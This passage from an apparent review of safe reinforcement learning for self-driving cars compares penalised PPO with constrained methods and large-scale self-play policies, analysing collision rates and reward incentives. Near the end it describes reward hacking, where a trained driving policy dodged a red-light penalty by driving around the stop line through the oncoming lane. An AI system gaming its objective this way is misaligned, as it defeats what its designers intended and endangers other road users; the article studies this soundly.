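PPO-Lagrangian did better than PPO with a penalty on all three measures. Its cost was 45 per cent lower, and it reached its destination more than twice as often. These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, but they do not show that a limit is better than a penalty in principle, because every policy available to PPO-Lagrangian was also available to PPO with a penalty. The penalised version had evidently not found a good policy after 500,000 steps, an eighth as many as in the intersection study.

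The SAC results look more like a trade-off between safety and performance. The Lagrangian version reduced cost by 44 per cent with almost the same reward, but its success rate was 9 percentage points lower. The difference in success rate is less certain because SAC-Lagrangian's results varied considerably between seeds. None of the constrained methods met the cost limit of 1.

Li and colleagues conclude that safety constraints are preferable to shaping the reward by hand. But they tested only one penalty, and it was apparently small. If they subtracted the cost from the reward without weighting it, as their description suggests, the car lost 1 point for each step of contact, which it could recover by driving one metre. A larger penalty might have narrowed the gap in cost.

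They also varied the number of training maps. With few maps, both versions of PPO had high costs on new maps even when their training costs were low. Training on more maps reduced the problem. Lian and colleagues trained and tested their cars at a single intersection, so both the baselines and the constrained methods could have considerably higher collision rates elsewhere.

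## Four other driving experiments with unconstrained PPO

In the intersection study, PPO drove faster than the constrained methods and collided in 44 per cent of episodes. Four other research groups have run PPO without a cost limit on driving tasks, using rewards that treat collisions differently. In all four experiments, some of the PPO cars collided often. The evidence that they were also fast is much weaker, because two groups report no speeds and PPO was not the fastest method in the other two groups' main comparisons.

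### One policy for three cars

Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) ran an early comparison of PPO with constrained methods in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*. Three cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, each on a fixed path, and a single policy sets the acceleration of all three. The policy therefore has to coordinate the cars, with no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians to predict. Speeds must stay between 6 and 14 metres per second (22 to 50 km/h), so no car can stop and wait.

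The policy earns 10 points for each car that gets through and another 10 for completing the whole task, and loses 1 point per time step. A collision adds 50 to a separate risk signal, on which the constrained methods have a limit of 5, and subtracts nothing from the reward. PPO doesn't use the risk signal, so a collision can affect its training only by keeping cars from getting through.

PPO settled at an average risk of about 30, six times the limit. Wen and colleagues give no collision rate, but if an episode contains at most one collision and the risk is not discounted, a risk of 30 means collisions in 60 per cent of episodes, whereas the limit would allow 10 per cent.

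PPO also had the lowest return, at −15, compared with −5 for CPO. The method proposed by Wen and colleagues reached 0, which they describe as the theoretical maximum. The reward depends only on time and on cars getting through, so PPO's cars, as well as being unsafe, must have taken longer or got through less often. PPO had stopped at a poor policy, as it did on some of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, possibly because all three algorithms shared the same settings, with no separate tuning for PPO. Each learner also collected only 16 steps between updates, compared with the batches of 200,000 listed in the intersection study.

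The proposed method is CPO with several learners that drive in parallel under the same policy. CPO's recovery step ignores the reward, and a batch that begins in a dangerous situation can trigger it even if the policy drives well elsewhere. To address this, each learner checks its own batch. The policy update uses only the batches for which some permitted step meets the limit, and the recovery step applies only if no batch qualifies. The networks that predict reward and risk still learn from every batch.

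The parallel method reached its final return after about 800 rounds of training, and CPO needed about 1,400. A drawback is that the policy update leaves out the most dangerous batches, which may be the most informative.

Wen and colleagues also tested a single car that had to stay in a lane 3 metres wide at 50 km/h. The reward fell with the square of the car's distance from the lane's centre, by 25 points per step at the edge. PPO's car left the lane several times during training, but its final policy kept it inside. The lane task is easier than the crossing, so the comparison is not exact, but the results fit the difference in reward. The behaviour that earned the most in the lane was also safe, while the reward at the crossing did not include collisions.

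### Three levels of traffic

A penalty in the reward did not keep PPO's collision rate low in a 2026 experiment with heavier traffic. Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, compared three controllers at an intersection without traffic lights, using Highway-Env, a simulator with simplified vehicle physics. The easy level starts with two other vehicles, the moderate level with five and the hard level with ten, and new vehicles also arrive more often at the harder levels. The three controllers were:

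- **PPO**, which controlled the car directly.
- **Model predictive control (MPC)**, which uses a model of the car's motion to plan the next 1.6 seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. If it predicts a collision within a set time, assuming that other vehicles keep their speed and direction, it slows the car to a stop.
- **A hybrid**, in which a policy trained with PPO chooses the target speed and MPC does the steering and acceleration. It keeps the MPC rule for slowing down.

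The reward subtracts 50 points for a collision and 10 for leaving the road, and adds 20 for arriving. At each step the car also earns up to 1.5 points in proportion to its speed, 0.2 for surviving, and up to 0.3 for staying in the middle of the lane. It receives small penalties for getting close to other vehicles and for abrupt changes in acceleration. The hybrid trained on the same reward for the same 4 million steps.

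Each controller drove 1,000 test episodes per level.

| Difficulty | PPO: collisions | PPO: success | MPC: collisions | MPC: success | Hybrid: collisions | Hybrid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.9% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 89.4% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Moderate | 26.1% | 73.8% | 22.3% | 77.6% | 17.2% | 82.6% |
| Hard | 42.1% | 53.3% | 36.4% | 62.8% | 32.2% | 67.3% |
| All levels | 24.7% | 70.2% | 23.1% | 76.6% | 18.2% | 81.6% |

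PPO's collision rate of 42.1 per cent at the hard level is close to its 44 per cent in the intersection study, but much of it is due to the traffic. The other vehicles do not try to avoid the car, and Rahmani and colleagues deliberately included conflicts that no controller could escape. PPO's collision rate rose by 36 percentage points from the easy to the hard level, but the hybrid's also rose by 27. PPO's rate was less than one point higher than the hybrid's at the easy level and about 10 points higher at the hard level.

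The size of the collision penalty does not seem to explain PPO's collision rate either, because this reward gives the car little reason to hurry. A car that waits in the middle of its lane still receives half a point per step. Suppose that a crossing takes five seconds at full speed and that any collision happens after one second. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, and leaving out the small penalties, waiting two seconds lowers the return by about 7.5 points. Going first then gives a higher expected return only if the risk of a collision is below about 6 per cent. Without discounting, waiting would even increase the return. Where PPO collided more often than the hybrid, it had probably failed to learn the best policy for its reward.

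Rahmani and colleagues found that PPO collided slightly more often than MPC over all levels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). PPO had 4.6 fewer collisions than MPC per 100 episodes at the easy level, but 3.8 more at the moderate level and 5.7 more at the hard level. With 1,000 episodes per level, the easy and hard differences are too large to attribute to chance, and the moderate one is borderline.

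PPO's low collision rate at the easy level also makes its driving look better than it was. Its car left the road or ran out of time in a further 10.7 per cent of easy episodes. Across all levels, most of these failures happened because the car left the road. MPC almost never left the road, because it plans with a model of how the car moves.

Over all levels, the hybrid had 21 per cent fewer collisions than MPC and 26 per cent fewer than PPO, and both differences were significant. At the hard level, its advantage over MPC was not quite significant (p = 0.053). Rahmani and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so these tests account only for variation between episodes.

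The same policies also drove on a motorway slip road that was not in their training. PPO's car left the road within the first few steps in all 3,000 episodes, so its collision rate was zero. The hybrid and MPC both merged successfully in every easy and moderate episode. At the hard level, the hybrid collided in 16.7 per cent of episodes and MPC in 12.2 per cent, so the speeds the hybrid had learned at the intersection made merging more dangerous.

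Rahmani and colleagues do not report speeds or crossing times, so their results cannot show whether PPO saved time by taking risks. They attribute some of MPC's failures to running out of time through excessive caution. Such failures must have been rare, though, because timeouts and road departures together account for only 0.3 per cent of MPC's episodes. They did not test a constrained reinforcement learning method, and they list this as a limitation. The hybrid differs from PPO in both its safety rule and what its policy controls, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of a constraint.

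### A car that collides while hardly moving

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reported a different kind of failure in CARLA. Their method, PPO-LTL, uses rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of events, such as "never collide" or "eventually reach the destination". It translates each rule into an automaton, a small program that tracks the drive and issues a cost when the car breaks the rule. These costs enter training through Lagrange multipliers, as in PPO-Lagrangian. The unconstrained baseline was plain PPO.

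The table shows the baseline and four of the other methods, including both versions of PPO-LTL. Shielding blocks actions that a safety check rejects. The figures after ± show the variation across three training runs.

| Method | Collision rate | Distance | Speed | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 6.58 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.78 | 0.96 | 0.077 |
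| PPO with shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 18.87 | 10.63 | 0.072 |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 5.96 | 3.57 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 12.79 | 1.48 | 0.236 |

PPO's car was unsafe and slow. Zhang and colleagues do not state the units of distance and speed, but if they are metres and km/h, the car covered less than 7 metres at about a tenth of walking pace. Even if the speed is in metres per second, it was a third of walking pace.

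PPO's collision rate of 0.262 is harder to interpret because it does not match the other reported figures. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates as the number of violations divided by the number of steps. At 0.262 collisions per step, PPO's reported episode length of 4,030 steps would mean more than 1,000 collisions per episode. They report 8, which would be a rate of 0.002. The collision counts do not seem to refer to single episodes either, because PPO with shielding has 164 collisions and an episode length of 93 steps.

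The figure of 0.262 would fit PPO better as a share of episodes. PPO's 100,000 training steps make up about 25 episodes of 4,030 steps, and 8 collisions in 25 episodes would be 32 per cent, not far from 26. The same calculation works less well for several other methods, so the units remain unclear, and the 0.262 cannot safely be compared directly with the 44 per cent in the intersection study.

The reason for the crawling is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues do not specify the CARLA reward. In their general formulation, the reward is never negative and violations appear only in the cost. If the CARLA reward follows this pattern, PPO's only loss from a collision was the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. A car that earned a little at every step, even when almost stationary, would then benefit from prolonging the episode, which it could easily do by crawling.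 Consistent with this, PPO's episodes lasted about 43 times as long as those of PPO with shielding, which drove much faster.

Short training is at least as likely an explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, a fortieth as many as in the intersection study. Even the best method completed only 24 per cent of its route on average, so none had properly learned to drive. A difference in collision rate between such policies is weak evidence of a safety constraint's effect.

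The differences are also small relative to the noise. Zhang and colleagues report that strict PPO-LTL reduced the collision rate by 45 per cent compared with PPO. But the difference is 0.12, and with three runs each, its standard error is about 0.09. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian differ even less. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's average multiplier was only 0.01, so the algorithm was almost the same as PPO.

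In a second task, a simulated robot had to visit coloured zones in a prescribed order, with a penalty for hitting a wall. Unconstrained PPO had the lowest wall-hit rate of the six methods, 3.7 per cent, so by this measure it was no less safe than the constrained methods. The difference between it and the two versions of PPO-LTL was within the variation between runs. PPO received no signal about the order of the zones, so it could not learn to follow it.

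### The same algorithm with different rewards

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of rewarding a car in CARLA, using identical networks, inputs, controls and training settings, which makes the effect of the reward easier to see. The paper's own reward uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to judge during training how dangerous a scene is. The more dangerous the scene, the lower the speed that earns the most reward. None of the 12 methods has a cost limit.

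The cars trained in a small town with 20 each of other vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. An episode ended if the car collided, strayed more than 3 metres from the lane's centre or spent over 90 seconds almost stationary. Two agents trained with PPO, on rewards from earlier research:

- **ChatScene-PPO** loses points for strong acceleration and abrupt steering, and receives a constant amount at each step.
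- **ASAP-PPO** earns points for progress along the route, arriving and overtaking, and loses points for collisions and for crossing the road boundary.

Most of the others, including DriveVLM-RL, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC). Among these, TIRL-SAC loses 1 point for a collision and otherwise receives nothing, while Chen-SAC is rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions, drifting from the lane and abrupt steering. Huang and colleagues describe these rewards in words but don't give the weights, so the relative size of the collision penalties is unknown.

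The table shows how the policies drove on ten test routes in the same town, averaged over three training runs.

| Agent | Average speed (km/h) | Distance (m) | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Speed at impact (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 14.8 | 128 | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 |
| ASAP-PPO | 11.5 | 25 | 0% | 0.67 | 7.1 |
| Chen-SAC | 24.3 | 162 | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
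| DriveVLM-RL | 14.5 | 187 | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

The two SAC agents show most clearly how much the reward matters. They used the same algorithm, but one drove at 24 km/h and crashed in half its episodes, while the other, TIRL-SAC, barely moved, because a car that can only lose points by colliding does best by staying still. PPO probably responds to this reward in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tested TIRL-PPO, presumably with the same reward, and its average speed was 0.07, even lower than that of their plain PPO.

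ChatScene-PPO kept driving and crashed. Its reward may have contributed, because braking hard for a pedestrian immediately incurs a penalty for strong acceleration. But a stationary car also avoids this penalty, so the published description doesn't fully explain why the car kept moving. The 90-second limit may have made stopping less attractive, or the reward may include another term that encourages driving.

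Huang and colleagues write that ASAP-PPO "nearly stalls" and touches other objects at very low speed, but their figures only partly support this. The collision speed they cite, 0.04 km/h during training, is an average over all time steps, including those without a collision. In the tests, its collisions were slightly faster than ChatScene-PPO's. Its average speed during training was 18.7 km/h, which also does not suggest a stationary car. However, it covered very little ground, and its test speed varied so much between training runs that some of its policies may have stalled while others crashed soon after starting. ASAP-PPO had the highest collision rate in the tests, even though its reward explicitly penalises collisions.

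Huang and colleagues also retrained ChatScene-PPO without any collision penalty, and no longer ended the episode when the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. On the test routes, the retrained car had 0.53 collisions per episode, compared with 0.60 with the original training, and its success rate was 47 per cent, up from 40. Both changes are within the variation between runs. The original penalty therefore had no measurable effect on how often this car crashed, either because it was too small or because PPO had not learned to avoid it.

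Tests with different amounts of traffic show what ChatScene-PPO failed to learn.

| Other vehicles | ChatScene-PPO: speed (km/h) | ChatScene-PPO: collisions per episode | DriveVLM-RL: speed (km/h) | DriveVLM-RL: collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.10 | 16.4 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 0.60 | 14.5 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 14.7 | 0.80 | 10.7 | 0.30 |

As traffic got denser, ChatScene-PPO kept almost the same speed and its collisions increased eightfold, while DriveVLM-RL slowed down by a third. Part of this difference could come from the algorithm, since DriveVLM-RL trained with SAC, but its reward also directly encourages slowing down in dangerous scenes. With 20 other vehicles, the two cars were about equally fast, but the PPO car crashed three times as often. The intersection study's pattern, in which the PPO car was both clearly faster and less safe, appeared only in the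 densest traffic, because DriveVLM-RL had slowed down.

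## Driving policies trained with PPO by large-scale self-play

Some PPO policies without a cost limit hardly ever collide in simulation. Their developers trained them for far more than the 4 million steps used in the intersection study, in traffic that was also learning. These results are the strongest evidence that an unconstrained policy need not drive dangerously.

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a simulated scene. Each copy has its own destination and observes the scene from its own position, and PPO updates the shared policy using experience from all of them. At first the copies drive at random and crash often, which provides plenty of collision data without anyone scripting dangerous situations. The surrounding traffic also drives better as training continues, because every vehicle uses the same policy.

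Both drivers in a conflict also learn to resolve it. When two copies of the policy collide, both lose points and become more likely to brake or swerve next time. In the intersection study, the cyclist followed a script, so only the car could learn.

### GigaFlow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, describes the largest of these experiments. Its simulator, GigaFlow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. A single policy controls the cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians. It trained for a trillion steps, 250,000 times as many as in the intersection study. That amounts to 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years, of driving, but training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

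The policy earns 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reaches. It loses $\alpha + 0.1v$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second, where the simulator draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 3 for each vehicle in each episode. Other terms penalise leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration, and most of their weights also vary. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving but not those of other vehicles, so it learns a range of driving styles and has to cope with drivers of unknown caution. Some vehicles also brake sharply at random or temporarily fail to detect the others. After training, a user can choose reward weights that produce cautious driving without retraining the policy.

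This reward gives the car little reason to hurry. The discount factor is 0.999 and each training step lasts 0.3 seconds, so the effective horizon is five minutes. Waiting two seconds lowers the value of a 1-point goal by about 0.7 per cent. With the highest collision weight, a crash at 4 metres per second loses 3.4 points, so going first is worthwhile only if the crash risk is below about 0.2 per cent. The estimates for the intersection study ranged from 0.5 to 34 per cent.

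Discounting still makes later rewards worth somewhat less, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights in training to 10 seconds or less. Suppose a car will soon earn 4 points and would lose 1 point for running the light. Waiting 10 seconds lowers the value of those 4 points by 0.13, so stopping is better. Waiting two minutes would lower it by 1.3, so running the light would have the higher return. In the benchmarks, the trained policy also waited at much longer lights, apparently because it had learned to react to the light itself.

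The researchers also filtered the data PPO learns from. Most driving is uneventful and has advantages close to zero, so they discarded every step whose estimated advantage was below 1 per cent of the recent maximum. This removed about 80 per cent of the data. In shorter training runs without this filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark.

In a test with 50 cautious copies of the GigaFlow policy on each map, vehicles drove an average of 3 million km before colliding or leaving the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and a figure of 24,800 km for San Francisco. GigaFlow's figure includes minor contacts that nobody would report to the police, which makes the policy look worse in the comparison. But the policy also had advantages, since every other driver was a careful copy and it received the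 positions of nearby vehicles directly.

The GigaFlow policy also did well in traffic it had not trained with. Waymax, another simulator, starts from scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The other vehicles follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, about 0.4 per cent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, the scene began with a collision or an IDM car swerved into the policy's car.

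Each scene lasts only eight seconds, so the whole test covers 98 hours of driving. The five avoidable collisions amount to about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident in 17.5 years when the policy drives among copies of itself. The scenes may be busier than ordinary driving, and some of the five collisions involved errors in the recorded data, but the gap is still very large.

### Low collision rates with a simple reward

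A much smaller experiment also produced low collision rates. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 50,000 parameters for a day on one GPU. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. They report 1 billion training steps in one place and 2 billion in another, 250 to 500 times the intersection study's budget.

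They tested the policy on 10,000 unseen scenes from the Waymo data, again with copies of the policy driving the other cars. On average, 99.81 per cent of the cars in a scene reached their goal within nine seconds, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road.

The size of the penalty cannot explain this result. A collision does not end the episode, so a car that hits another once and still arrives earns 0.25 points, while a parked car earns nothing. Knox and colleagues criticised driving rewards for ranking a crash above staying parked. But the cars had little to gain from crashing, because human drivers had completed the same trips in nine seconds and so a safe route almost always existed. The simulator also removed each car once it arrived, which reduced the traffic.

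The tendency to hurry nevertheless appears in later work by several of the same researchers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a plain PPO policy by self-play for 20 billion steps. Its episodes lasted 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for a version trained to stay close to human driving. The researchers attribute the difference to discounting. Unconstrained PPO was also fast here, but its collision rate was far lower than in the intersection study.

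### Unfamiliar traffic

In the 2026 experiment, the plain policy collided in 1.0 per cent of tests when copies of it drove the other vehicles, and in 2.7 per cent when the other vehicles followed recorded human paths. Vehicles on recorded paths cannot react and may hit the policy's car from behind, but the policy was at fault in 2.1 per cent of these tests. Almost a quarter of the at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's velocity by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially.

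Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies against recorded traffic. These policies were at fault in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tests with recorded traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the policy drove all the cars. Both kinds of policy therefore did best in the traffic they had trained with.

More training did not solve this problem in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a benchmark published in May 2026. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues trained PPO policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, 25,000 times the intersection study's budget, and tested them on 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. With the simpler of two rewards, the at-fault collision rate was near zero throughout training when copies of the same policy drove the other cars. With IDM cars it was about ten times as high, and it did not fall steadily with more training. The gap was even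 larger with a more detailed reward that included terms for comfort and lane keeping.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policies overfitted to their training opponents, but their scores suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The benchmark scores each drive from 0 to 100 and gives zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to arrive. PPO's average score fell 22 per cent, from 59.5 among copies of itself to 46.7 among IDM cars. Two rule-based planners, which cannot overfit to opponents, lost 17 and 27 per cent after the same change. Cars driven by the PPO policy therefore seem to be easier traffic than IDM cars for any planner.

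GigaFlow's policy handled IDM cars better than a PPO policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained by self-play. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving in four cities, GigaFlow's policy scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 91.5 for theirs. They attribute the difference to GigaFlow's varied reward weights, which expose the policy to many driving styles. The two policies also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward weights.

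### Loopholes and private conventions

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GigaFlow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. They randomised the reward weights and trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's. In Waymax, both collided several times as often as GigaFlow.

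The table compares the self-play policies. The first three results come from the same benchmark, but the others use different scenes and ways of counting. The step counts for the Tartu policies follow from the reported years of driving.

| Policy | Training steps | Multiple of 4 million | Other vehicles in test | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 1,000 billion | 250,000 | IDM | 0.43% |
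| Sisask and colleagues, Deep Sets network | about 200 billion | 50,000 | IDM | 4.32% |
| Sisask and colleagues, Transformer network | about 18 billion | 4,500 | IDM | 2.20% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025 | 1–2 billion | 250–500 | copies | 0.44% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026, plain PPO | 20 billion | 5,000 | copies | 1.0% |
| The same policy | 20 billion | 5,000 | recorded human paths | 2.7% |

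The Deep Sets policy was trained on 11 times as much experience as the Transformer policy but collided twice as often, so the network's design mattered as well as the amount of training.

On CARLA routes, the Transformer policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow's did, but it committed far more red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of these violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not penalise. In the other 16 per cent, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. This worked because the penalty applied only to crossing the line on red, and the line covered only the lane entering the junction.

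This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. A larger penalty would not have prevented it, because the car never triggered the penalty. A limit on a cost that used the same stop line would have failed for the same reason. Preventing it requires a better definition of the violation, such as any entry into the junction on red.

Some of the policy's other behaviours were safe only when every car ran the same policy. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The policy had learned a convention for who goes first that did not match the traffic rules, so a human driver who expects priority on the main road could collide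 with a car that follows it. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that policies trained by self-play to maximise reward may fail to coordinate safely with people.

In the Tartu training, pedestrians followed fixed paths and the policy received no specific reward for yielding to them. In 15 per cent of tests where a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the policy drove across in front of them.

### What can stand in for a cost limit

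More training can teach a policy to avoid collisions that lower its return. In one GigaFlow test, cars had to merge past an obstruction that blocked several lanes. After 100 million training steps they still left their lanes and crashed, and they all got through reliably only after 100 billion. More training might also have helped PPO in the intersection study, although a single junction is easier to learn than a whole road network. But more training can't remove collisions that increase the return, as in the go-or-wait example.

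Training against varied opponents reduces a policy's dependence on other drivers' caution but cannot eliminate it. In the Tartu training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, compared with about 19 per cent expected if weights had no effect. When one vehicle had such a low weight, the other vehicle's weight made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to avoid colliding with a careless one.

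Human data can bring the policy's conventions closer to those of real drivers. In the 2026 experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a PPO policy by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the imitator's choices. The at-fault collision rate with recorded traffic fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent, but the policy left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of tests instead of 0.6. With a similar policy based on somewhat more human data, only 2 per cent of at-fault collisions exceeded the 15 mph threshold.

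Another option is to check the policy's actions while it drives. Distelzweig and colleagues combined PPO with a rule-based planner that takes control whenever it finds an acceptable path. When it finds none, the system simulates several of PPO's preferred actions for one second and picks the best. The combination raised the nuPlan score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 91.5 to 98.4, level with GigaFlow.

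Reward design is the closest substitute for a constraint. A GigaFlow user could raise the collision weight, measure the collision rate and repeat until the rate was acceptable. A Lagrangian method makes a similar adjustment automatically during training. None of these studies reports a constrained method trained at the same scale, so they don't show whether a cost limit would reduce collisions further.

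### Why simulation cannot bound the risk on real roads

A collision rate depends on the other road users as well as the policy. Let $p(\pi,\omega)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ collides in an encounter with road users who behave according to $\omega$. Self-play measures $p(\pi,\pi)$, because the others are copies. For different road users,

$$p(\pi,\omega) \le p(\pi,\pi) + D$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of possible encounters, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If real road users often do things that copies almost never do, $D$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Even a small difference matters. If 1 per cent of encounters involve behaviour that never occurs among copies, a policy with a perfect record in self-play could still collide in up to 1 per cent of encounters.

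More simulated driving gives a more precise estimate of $p(\pi,\pi)$ but no information about $D$. Tests with IDM cars or recorded drivers add estimates for other kinds of traffic, and a policy that does well in all of them is more likely to cope with a new kind. These tests still do not cover a cyclist who behaves unlike any road user in them. Constrained methods have the same problem, because they also measure costs in simulated traffic.

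The simulations also simplify perception. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that researchers must transfer such policies to physical vehicles and model sensors much more closely before making claims about real roads. Sisask and colleagues, who plan to make that transfer, consider their collision and off-road rates "too high for real-world use".
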